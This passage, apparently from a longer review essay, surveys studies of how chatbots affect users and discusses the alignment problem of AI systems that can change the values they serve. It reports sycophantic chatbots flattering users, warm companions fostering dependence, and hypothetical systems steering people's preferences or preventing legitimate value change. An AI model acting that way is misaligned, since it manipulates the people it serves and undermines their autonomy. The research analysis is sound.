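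Later evidence suggests that many users no longer see the supposedly distinctive human attributes as unique to humans. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterwards, 78% rated the chatbot as empathetic and 75% as conscious. The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and its instructions prevented it from claiming human characteristics.

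These percentages probably exaggerate how much the participants cared about consciousness. When they explained in their own words what had or hadn't seemed human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers compared a plain chatbot with one that had a human name, a casual style and a warm manner. People rated the warmer chatbot about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but no more conscious.

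Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' results bear on Santoro and Monin's work, though the study was not an attempt to replicate it. If most users already credit chatbots with empathy, empathy can no longer set people apart from machines, and readers today might emphasise different attributes or react less strongly.

Crediting machines with feelings may also lower people's opinion of other people. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, build on the finding that people trust politicians in general less after thinking about one caught in a scandal. They argue that a machine with apparent feelings can similarly affect how people view humans in general. People who see such a machine as similar to a human move their judgements of the two closer together. The machine then seems more human, but people seem less human, because most people still think the machine has less of a mind than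 a person does.

Kim and McGill ran five main studies and three supplementary ones. In the first, participants who saw robots as more socially and emotionally capable also saw them as having more of a mind, and were more supportive of inconsiderate and inhumane treatment of employees. In the second, participants attributed less humanity to other people after encountering an emotionally capable machine, but a machine with abilities beyond any human's had the opposite effect. The third study showed that emotional abilities caused this dehumanization and purely intellectual ones did not. The dehumanization also occurred with software that had no body, and affected both real and hypothetical consumer choices. Kim and McGill expect it to extend well beyond the workplace, but the mistreatment they studied was of employees.

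This seems to conflict with Santoro and Monin's result, but both could be right. Someone might decide that feelings are essential to being human and still, after talking to a sympathetic chatbot, pay less attention to a cashier's feelings. The type of AI also matters. An article about AI in general probably makes readers think of logic and language, which leaves feelings as something only humans have. A machine that appears to have feelings removes that difference. In both cases, a short text or brief encounter changed how participants thought about humans, so their idea of what humans are seems easily influenced, though their own capacity to feel or reason need not have changed.

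### Whether users become more like machines

In September 2026, newspapers reported that AI might be making its users more robotic. Their source was a paper in the journal AI & Society by Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and colleagues, which ScienceAlert describes as entirely theoretical. Despite its alarming headline, The Star's *Scientists warn about a creepy new AI side effect on humans* (2026) explained that the scientists had done no experiments and were describing what they thought was likely to happen. The University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, may have added to the confusion by announcing that the research "has found" an effect on how consumers see themselves.

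Ozturkcan and colleagues argue that customer service robots and chatbots, which companies design to imitate human speech and emotion, change how customers communicate. In their account, these systems handle clear, predictable customers more easily than rambling or eccentric ones. People tend to mirror whoever they are talking to, often without noticing, so customers start to communicate in the way the system handles best. With enough repetition, they internalise this manner and it becomes part of how they see themselves, a result the researchers call "robotoid humanness".

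Internalisation is the weakest step. In Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), Toral-Manson gives early signs of the change, such as people altering how they speak to voice assistants and writing job applications for screening software rather than for people. But The Star offers a simpler explanation, that people respond to incentives. A customer who uses short, flat phrases to get a refund from a chatbot may be as talkative as ever at dinner. Tourists who simplify their English abroad do not usually keep speaking that way at home.

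The researchers propose experiments to measure whether people express themselves more clearly, consistently and predictably over repeated conversations with AI. They expect the largest changes with the most humanlike systems. An experimenter would also need to record how the same people talk to their friends, to tell whether they have changed or have just found a convenient way to talk to machines.

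*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured a change in how users see themselves. In the experiment, 92 American adults each had one text conversation with GPT-4o, lasting nine minutes on average. Half the participants, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half discussed impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. All participants rated themselves on 20 traits, from 0 to 100%, before and after the conversation.

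Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate itself 100 times on the same traits and took the average. They then measured how far each person was from the chatbot by adding up the differences:

*D* = |*p*₁ − *c*₁| + |*p*₂ − *c*₂| + … + |*p*₂₀ − *c*₂₀|

Here *p*₁ is the person's rating of themselves on the first trait and *c*₁ is the chatbot's, with 100% counted as 1. After personal conversations, the average *D* fell from 4.19 to 3.83, a little under two percentage points per trait. After impersonal conversations, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, a change small enough to be due to chance. The participants who discussed personal topics also became slightly more similar to one another, and 72% of them noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

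The main weakness is that Li and colleagues varied the topic but not the chatbot's personality, so they cannot separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of talking about oneself. If GPT-4o rated itself highly on pleasant traits, as seems likely, anything that made participants feel better about themselves would have moved them towards it. A stronger test would be to give some people a gloomy or abrasive chatbot and see whether they moved towards that one too.

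The shift was also small compared with ordinary fluctuation. People's two ratings of themselves differed by an average of almost 8 points per trait, up or down, and most of that movement did not bring them closer to the chatbot. Moreover, someone who describes himself as more enthusiastic after a pleasant chat has not necessarily become more enthusiastic. Li and colleagues describe the changes as short-term and leave open whether they last or build up with repeated use.

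### Flattery and conduct towards other people

The evidence is better on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

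They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute, read a reply that either supported or criticised them, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. A preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), includes the flattering chatbot's instructions, which were to answer as someone who saw the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The table shows how people who received flattery differed from people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

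| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 2.07 points higher (62%) | 1.34 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 points higher (43%) | 1.04 points lower (21%) |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 1.03 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

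The effects were smaller when the dispute was real, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. Participants' messages to the other person changed as well as their stated intentions. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were about 13% more willing to return to it.

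Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference between the flattering and critical replies may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. In the live chats, the researchers also had only one side of each story, and some participants may have had little to apologise for. All the measurements came soon after one reply or one conversation.

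The label on the reply made no significant difference to these judgements. Participants said they trusted a reply more if they believed a person had written it, but flattery swayed them about equally either way. This suggests that the chatbots' flattery worked because of a weakness people already had. Flattery is much older than computers, but AI makes it available to almost anyone at any hour.

More exposure to flattering AI could still have effects that a single conversation does not. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported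 less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose a style of AI, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

This is closer to a change in how people live than anything measured after a nine-minute chat. But the participants reported their own satisfaction, and a person can become less satisfied with friends without seeing them less or treating them worse. A follow-up study that surveyed the friends would help determine whether the participants' behavior changed too.

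### A month with an AI companion

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment that controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics. The experiment also randomised whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations and how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship.

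To vary the chatbot's warmth in measured amounts, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it produced text. The altered activity is *h* + *λv*, where *h* is the original activity, *v* is the vector and *λ* sets the strength. At *λ* = 1 the chatbot was very warm and talked about its supposed feelings and experiences. At *λ* = 0 it behaved as usual, and at *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal.

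At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, however, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end they were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment was strongest at *λ* = 0.5, not at the maximum, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

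Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants had come to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern resembles an early stage of dependence, but it is not addiction, which involves continuing despite serious harm.

The wider effects on participants' lives were much smaller. After a month, users of the warmer and colder versions did not differ detectably on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations did not necessarily cause harm, because the people who had them were no worse off than a separate group who had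 talked to the chatbot only once, while the people who discussed politics were slightly better off than that group. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the separate group, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The results seem somewhat inconsistent with the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the country, the questions and the chatbot's behaviour. A chatbot can be warm without flattering people, and people can be less satisfied with conversations without becoming lonelier. The evidence so far suggests that a few weeks of regular use can change whom people turn to and how they feel about it, but does not show that their ability to form relationships has changed.

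After a month with the warmer versions, participants were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. They also saw their own chatbot as more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 14 points. Using the warmer versions also changed what they wanted from AI, which is a small example of the changing-target problem.

### What would show a change in human nature

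Almost any new technology changes habits. People who bought cars walked less, but few would call that a change in human nature. Researchers could look for three signs that AI has changed more than habits: its effects last after people stop using it, spread to people who never used it, and alter how children develop.

Kirk and colleagues directly measured whether effects last, but only for a single conversation. In this companion experiment, 1,506 people talked to one of the chatbots and answered questions again a month later. Those who had talked to a warmer version were no more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a colder one. The groups also did not differ in emotional and social health or in their beliefs about AI consciousness. Some of the shifts other researchers saw after one short chat would therefore probably fade too, but researchers would need to test this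 for self-image and willingness to apologise.

The four-week results describe people who had just finished a month of daily conversations, so they cannot show the effects of longer use or what remained a year later. A short break from AI would also be a poor test. *AI Is Already Shaping Who We Are* (2026), a Shorenstein Center essay on social media and AI, argues that taking a break from a phone doesn't reveal how years of algorithmic curation have already affected a person's thinking. A good experiment would follow people for months after they stopped using AI and test them in situations that don't involve it.

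Lasting effects alone would not show that AI had changed human nature. People rarely forget how to ride a bicycle, but cycling is still a learned skill. Under Samuels's definition, researchers would have to show that AI had altered an underlying mechanism, such as how people learn from one another, in most people. Under Stotz and Griffiths's broader view, the effects might not even have to last, since people don't consider parental care less important because children would fare badly if it stopped.

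None of the experiments described here measured whether AI's effects spread from users to non-users. To test this, researchers would need to study people who avoid AI but live or work with people who use it. For example, they could give chatbots to some school staff and not others, then see whether the non-users also became less willing to apologise. Some of the experiments do suggest how spread might begin. Kim and McGill studied harsher attitudes towards employees, and Cheng and colleagues counted apologies in messages to the other person in a dispute. In both cases, someone who never used the AI could be treated worse, but the researchers did not follow those people to see whether this changed them.

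None of these experiments examined children's development. Li and colleagues accepted only participants aged 21 or over, and Kirk and colleagues studied adults. Li and colleagues warn, however, that children may be more vulnerable because their self-image is less stable. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, but that figure doesn't measure how AI affects them.

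A useful study would follow children with different levels of exposure to AI from an early age and compare how they learn to read faces, settle quarrels and cope with people who disagree with them. It would have to separate the effects of AI from those of family income, parental attention and whatever led a lonely child to a chatbot. It would also need to include adults who started using AI at the same time. If the children changed in ways the adults did not, and still differed after they stopped using AI, that would be evidence that AI had affected their development. If both groups changed by the same amount and returned to normal when they stopped, habit would be the better explanation.

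## Aligning AI with values that it can change

In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, researchers set how warm the chatbot was, and the warmer versions made people want AI companions more. A capable AI that was learning what people value could discover effects like this on its own. Whether it used them would depend on the goal its developers had given it, and the goal of serving human values doesn't rule out using them.

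### Succeeding by changing people

Suppose a city hands its planning to such a system, and the residents want quiet streets. The system studies their choices and complaints, and learns that their opinions come from parents, schools, advertising, friends and, increasingly, AI. Its own reports and recommendations also affect what residents want. It can therefore reroute the traffic or, for less money, persuade residents that a noisy street is a lively one. An honest survey would find them satisfied either way.

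This is the changing-target problem. It can arise even when the system understands people correctly, and better understanding makes it worse. A system with a poor grasp of psychology would have to move the traffic because it couldn't change what people want.

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent already has some values while it is learning others. Those values can give it a motive to manipulate what it is taught, as when a planner who dislikes roadworks asks residents leading questions. Armstrong finds that designers can fully remove this motive in agents that assign probabilities to different possible goals. But even without the motive, an agent would still change people as a side effect of dealing with them. Its designers would have to decide whether it should learn the values people had before it arrived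 or the ones they had afterwards.

A familiar argument in AI safety seems to offer some protection. An agent judges every option by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. It would usually do less for that goal if it adopted a different one, so it will try to keep the goal it has. For the same reason, most parents would refuse a pill that ended their love for their children, even if it made their lives easier.

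The argument may be sound, but it doesn't help here, because an AI that changes what people value has not changed its own goal. An AI with the goal of serving human values is like a civil servant with a duty to obey the mayor. If the mayor loses an election, the civil servant obeys the new one, but the duty is the same. A civil servant who cared only about obedience would have no reason to defend the old mayor, and might quietly help whichever candidate seemed likely to give the easiest orders.

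Designers could instead tell the AI to serve the particular values that people hold today. The argument would then apply, but the AI would have a reason to stop people from changing their minds, even to give up a prejudice, because the change would threaten its goal. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, says that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. That seems the right aim, but it leaves open how to tell the two apart.

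### How far values could move

As long as AI can change people only by influencing them, the range of values it could produce is probably limited. Culture can greatly change what people want to eat, whom they want to marry and what they consider shameful, but it works on appetites it did not create. The Shakers, a Christian sect, persuaded thousands of people to give up sex, but there is little reason to think they abolished the desire for it. Attempts to push people much further usually rely on terror, crushing guilt or addiction, and tend to do visible damage.

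Genetic engineering, drugs and brain implants could remove much of this limit, because they could in principle alter the appetites themselves. People might use them to remove psychopathy or the readiness to dehumanise enemies, or for much worse purposes. If engineers could one day make a person who cared about almost nothing except collecting bottle caps, an AI told to serve human values could serve that person perfectly. Inherited changes would also last. Children raised in a strict sect can leave it and return to desires it suppressed, which children born without those desires could not do.

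No single change in values would have to look alarming. Parents and children in Roman Gaul always understood one another, yet after enough generations their descendants spoke French instead of Latin. Values could change in the same way, with each generation approving the next small step, until people cared about nothing that the first generation would recognise as worthwhile.

Values have always changed. A medieval bishop would be appalled by modern Europe, but most modern Europeans wouldn't want to return to his values. Some of the change came from learning. Someone who stops despising foreigners after working with a few may have always wanted to treat decent people decently, but been wrong about who they were. So we can't measure loss by how far values move from present ones. The new concern is that an AI system that benefits from a particular outcome could be steering the change.

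### A formal model

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. It begins with the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts one step at a time. At each time *t*, the world is in a state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function *R* gives the step a score. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. In this model, the reward function never changes.

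In their extended model, the person whom the AI serves also has a state, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*_θ. A single rule describes how the world and the person change together:

*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

This is the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the AI's action. Because the AI's action is one of the inputs, the AI can change the person. Different reward functions can now give the same step different scores, so someone has to decide which function's scores to add up before looking for the highest total.

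In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob currently scores each step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would score being left alone at −100 and being shown a theory at 100. The present Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them. The converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing, so no policy is best by both standards.

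Designers could treat Bob's values as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that depends on them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either amounts to judging each moment by the values Bob has at that moment, which is only one possible answer to the question of whose values count, or leaves that question open. They also prove that once designers have decided how to score a whole history of events, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward. The mathematics therefore doesn't prevent designers from implementing a decision about whose values count, but it doesn't help them make that decision either.

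### Ten days of reading or scrolling

In a hypothetical example, Marta values reading in the evenings at 5 points a day and scrolling through a social media feed at 2. The company behind the feed uses an AI that can influence her until she values reading at 1 and scrolling at 8, at which point she scrolls instead of reading. The totals for ten days depend on which values are used to calculate them.

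| Scored by | Ten days of reading | Ten days of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's old values | 50 | 20 |
| Marta's new values | 10 | 80 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person whose values change. To apply them to Marta, suppose that one day on the feed changes her values overnight, and that without the AI she would have continued reading and kept her old values.

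| Definition | Values that score each day | Result for Marta | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has that day | Feed, 74 to 50 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The ones she has at the end | Feed, 80 to 50 | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | The ones she had at the start | Reading, 50 to 20 | Can lock in early values |
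| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the AI | Reading, 50 to 20 | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has that day, but the AI may not affect how they develop | Reading, because the rule forbids the feed | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | Today's, for today only | Reading, 5 to 2 | Misses delayed harm |
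| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Reading, because the feed fails by her old values | Often permits only inaction |

The last definition is the paper's own proposal. An AI's policy passes only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Designers then choose a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. A reading tutor might pass if Marta would be glad of the lessons whatever values she came to have. The feed fails because it scores 20 by her old values, while leaving her alone scores 50.

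Real-time reward is perhaps the most natural definition, since it requires only that people like what they are getting when they get it. For Marta, which option scores higher depends on how far ahead the AI plans. On the first day, the feed scores 2 and reading scores 5. After two days both total 10, and after three the feed leads 18 to 15. In Bob's case, the higher-scoring option also changes at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of values and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than any average available without it, an AI that uses real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

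Limiting how far ahead an AI system plans prevents slow influence but can encourage quick influence, such as clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead keeps using it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

These definitions resemble methods that companies already use. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the training scores come from people's comparisons of a model's answers. This resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. That would help explain the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured.

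The match is loose, however, because the same training looks more like myopic reward if each whole reply counts as one step. Carroll and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions to draw these comparisons, and they use their examples to prove that each definition can fail, not to estimate how often it does.

### Averaging the old values and the new

A compromise would be to count both sets of values. If the old values get a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and the new values get the rest, the scores for ten days are:

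Reading = 50*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

Feed = 20*w* + 80(1 − *w*)

The two scores are equal when *w*, the weight on Marta's old values, is 0.7. Below that, the feed scores higher. With equal weights, for example, it scores 50 against 30. The threshold is high because moving Marta to the feed lowers the score by 30 points on her old values but raises it by 70 on her new ones.

People face a version of this choice without AI, for example when they decide whether to have children and expect parenthood to change what they care about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that they should use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. This is appealing because it gives their future values weight in the choice without letting them override everything they have cared about so far.

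The calculation assumes that a point means the same thing before and after the change, which is hard to establish. If Marta's new self uses bigger numbers for the same amount of enjoyment, the new scores might need halving. The feed would then score higher overall only if the old values had a weight below about 0.54. Another method would give each self's favourite option a score of 1 and the other option 0, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Neither adjustment would change what the old or new Marta would choose, so her choices alone cannot show which scale is right. She might compare the feed with how much she remembers enjoying novels, but the feed may have changed that memory.

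Some rough comparisons must be possible, or nobody could sensibly say they were happier in their last job. But 0.7 is much more precise than anything people could know about Marta.

Averaging is also riskier when an AI helps to produce the values being averaged. Suppose the AI could raise Marta's daily score for the feed to 80 instead of 8. The average would then favour reading only if her old values had more than 96% of the weight. An AI that maximised the average would therefore have a reason to create fanatics. Weighting each set of values by how long Marta holds it would make this worse, because if the AI changed her on the first evening, she would hold the new values for nine of the ten days.

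It is also unclear whether the Marta who loves the feed deserves a say. If the AI leaves Marta alone, that version of her will never exist, so nobody will be disappointed by ten days of reading. A woman deciding whether to become a mother has some reason to consider the wishes of the mother she might become, but it is much less clear that a company should consider the wishes of a customer it has not yet created.

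### Places to anchor

Several proposals avoid averaging by choosing a standard that the AI is not supposed to be able to move.

The simplest approach is to align AI with the values people had before advanced AI. People left plenty of evidence of these values, and later persuasion can't change them. But people in the 2020s had few considered opinions about choices that only later technology would make possible, and some of their opinions were prejudices. An AI permanently aligned with the values of 1800, for example, would have kept serving slaveholders.

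Carroll and colleagues show that aligning an AI with early values can fail even for one person. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and then acts on them. If the user, Charlie, initially approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them even when he would soon have doubted them. Retraining it regularly might not help, because by then Charlie could sincerely ask for more encouragement.

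Fixed early values can even lead an AI to change a person's mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet. He will hate it, but by his original standard the AI should keep him writing poetry.

An AI might instead try not to influence values at all. Carroll and colleagues count an AI as influencing a person if the person's values develop differently than they would have had the AI done nothing. This definition is clear but hard to apply once AI is part of ordinary life, because nobody can observe how a person would have turned out in a society with the same schools, jobs and medicine but no AI. Even if somebody could, a rule against all influence would prohibit too much. People go to tutors and therapists in order to change, and the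 rule would stop an AI from helping them do so, or from steering someone away from a gambling habit they would otherwise have developed.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would then act on the wishes that converged. If Marta had taken up the feed because she wrongly believed it kept her well informed, the extrapolation would remove that belief and any desire that depended on it. This fits the common view that a friend should care about what someone really wants and not only about what they ask for.

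The difficulty is that the change may also alter what sort of person Marta wishes to be. She may wish she read more before the change, and wish she were quicker and funnier online after it. Extrapolating from those two starting points might never lead to the same values. The designers would then have to choose a starting date, and would again face the problem of early values.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* adds that it is very hard to know whether the process converges, or whether only one result is possible. The essay also reports that Yudkowsky regarded the proposal as obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a form of privileged reward, and doubt that anyone could reach the idealised state of mind it requires. Roderick Firth's related theory in ethics appeals to an ideal observer who would have to be omniscient. An AI could only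 guess at what such a person would want, and people who disagreed with the guess would have no way to check it.

The same essay proposes evolved dispositions as a better foundation. They have the advantage that persuasion cannot change anyone's genes. Biologists can study which moral intuitions humans share and why natural selection favoured them. They can also predict when those intuitions will misfire, for example in situations our ancestors never faced. The essay admits that the intuitions rank outcomes only partially. They weigh strongly against killing everyone and in favour of fairness, but give almost no guidance on matters such as the geography of Jupiter's moons.

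Gene editing can, though, so designers would have to specify the human genome as it was at some date. The standard is also less reassuring in ordinary cases than in extreme ones, since an evolved taste for gossip and novelty might well favour Marta's feed over her novels. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers a deeper challenge from arguments that the evolutionary origin of our values is a reason to doubt them. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not the resulting values were good. The essay on evolutionary psychology avoids this dispute by describing what humans value without claiming that they are right to value it. But developers who built that description into an AI's goal would be treating it as a guide to what the AI ought to do, and would need a further argument for that.

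### Limits on how AI may influence people

Instead of choosing a final set of values, designers could restrict how an AI may affect them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this approach. They argue that preferences come in layers, from passing urges to practical goals, commitments and abstract values, and that people form preferences partly through using technology. Some influence is therefore unavoidable. They want AI to improve people's well-being as far as it can within five limits:

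- It should not increase conflict between the layers, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a commitment.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back at the end.
- The AI should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

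Several of these rules would guard against familiar abuses. The rule about beliefs excludes deception, and the rule about conflict counts against deliberately addictive design. The rule about endorsement is weaker than it looks, because the person judges by whatever preferences they have by then. Marta, looking back after ten days, would happily endorse the feed, and it could have changed her preferences without showing her anything false. Her protection therefore depends heavily on the limit on how far preferences may move.

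Kanwal and Tran define that limit by comparing the person's expected preferences at each time with those they would have under a baseline:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(*θ*ₜ with the AI, *θ*ₜ under the baseline)

Here *d* is some measure of distance. The total of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must stay within a budget, and no single Δ(*t*) may exceed a maximum. If distance is the sum of the changes in Marta's two scores, her shift from 5 and 2 to 1 and 8 has a size of 10. But the size of a change in preferences is a poor guide to how much it matters. A maximum of 4 would rule out Marta's shift, but it would still allow the AI to lower reading to 4 and raise the feed to 5, which is enough to make her stop reading.

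Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but Δ(*t*) measures how far Marta's preferences are from the baseline, not how far they have moved since yesterday. As written, the rule would let her preferences jump to the maximum overnight and then prevent even slow change beyond it. A lasting change also counts against the budget again every day, so a child who learned to love music from an AI tutor at six would still be using up the budget at sixteen.

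Designers could avoid that result by changing the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the proper comparison might be a human tutor, who would also have changed the child. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. These adjustments are sensible, but each depends on a judgement about which changes are good for people, as they say. They object to ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test, so a cautious AI would often do nothing. Their own limits give the AI more room to act by relying on designers to make more of these judgements.

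All the proposals reduce some risks. A rule against deception is worth having even though it would not have saved Marta's reading, and a record of what people wanted before they used a system would at least show that something had changed.

### Serving aspirations instead of flaws

A more ambitious idea is that AI should serve people's aspirations rather than their flaws. The argument is that human behaviour is evidence of both. Smokers who want to quit still buy cigarettes, and an AI that learned only from their purchases would infer that they wanted more. Satisfying a desire that someone regrets often doesn't help them, so an AI should find out which desires reflect the person they hope to be and give those priority.

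This is a convincing criticism of systems that learn only from clicks and purchases. It also gives the right answer for Marta if she has always hoped to be well read. But it requires a way to tell aspirations from flaws, and another example from Carroll and colleagues shows why the pattern of a person's preferences may not be enough to tell them apart.

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired and will resent it. These scores are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would still say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If they are right,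 no rule based only on the scores can give the correct answer in both cases. The AI would also need to know, for example, how each preference came about, whether it rests on false beliefs, and whether the person had asked for help.

We could ask the person for this information, but their answers may conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. This may be the lapse she was trying to guard against, or she may have thought about it and decided she would rather enjoy her meals. If the assistant always follows her earlier instruction, she can never change her mind, and if it always follows the later one, the earlier instruction was pointless.

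People can also aspire to things that others would call flaws. If Daniel, who has a violent temper, hopes to be feared, an AI that served his aspirations would help him frighten people. Calling this a false aspiration, as most people would want to, means appealing to a standard that Daniel does not accept. His children have a strong claim to a say in the matter because they live with his temper, whereas nobody has a similar claim over whether Marta reads novels.

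If the person does not decide, someone else must. The company that built the AI is in the best position to do it, but it is a poor judge because it earns money from the feed and can easily persuade itself that Marta's new enthusiasm is a discovery about herself. Carroll and colleagues note that these choices would be hard even for a developer who cared only about users' welfare, and that commercial pressure often works against users' welfare. A public body would have different incentives, but it might classify unpopular political or religious commitments as flaws. A majority of voters might do the same, and an AI that talked to them every day could influence the result.

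For choices that mainly affect one person, it seems best to let that person draw the line when the AI is not trying to persuade them, and to let them redraw it later. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI can handle such cases acceptably, because people already help friends whose wishes change, without needing a theory of which wishes count. A friend of Alice's might ask whether she was sure, or suggest waiting until tomorrow. Similarly, if Alice had agreed in advance, an assistant could wait a day before cancelling her diet, so that she could have the burger if she still wanted it the next day.

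## Making people morally better and the freedom to do wrong

An assistant that makes Alice wait a day for her burger doesn't change her appetite. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the worst human failings require more than that. They want scientists to look for ways to change people's motives through drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means, which they call moral bioenhancement.

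### The case for moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Human moral dispositions evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future.
2. Modern technology allows a few people to do enormous harm.
3. Education alone improves people too slowly to remove the danger.
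4. Therefore, scientists should look for biomedical means of moral enhancement, and people should use them alongside the traditional ones.

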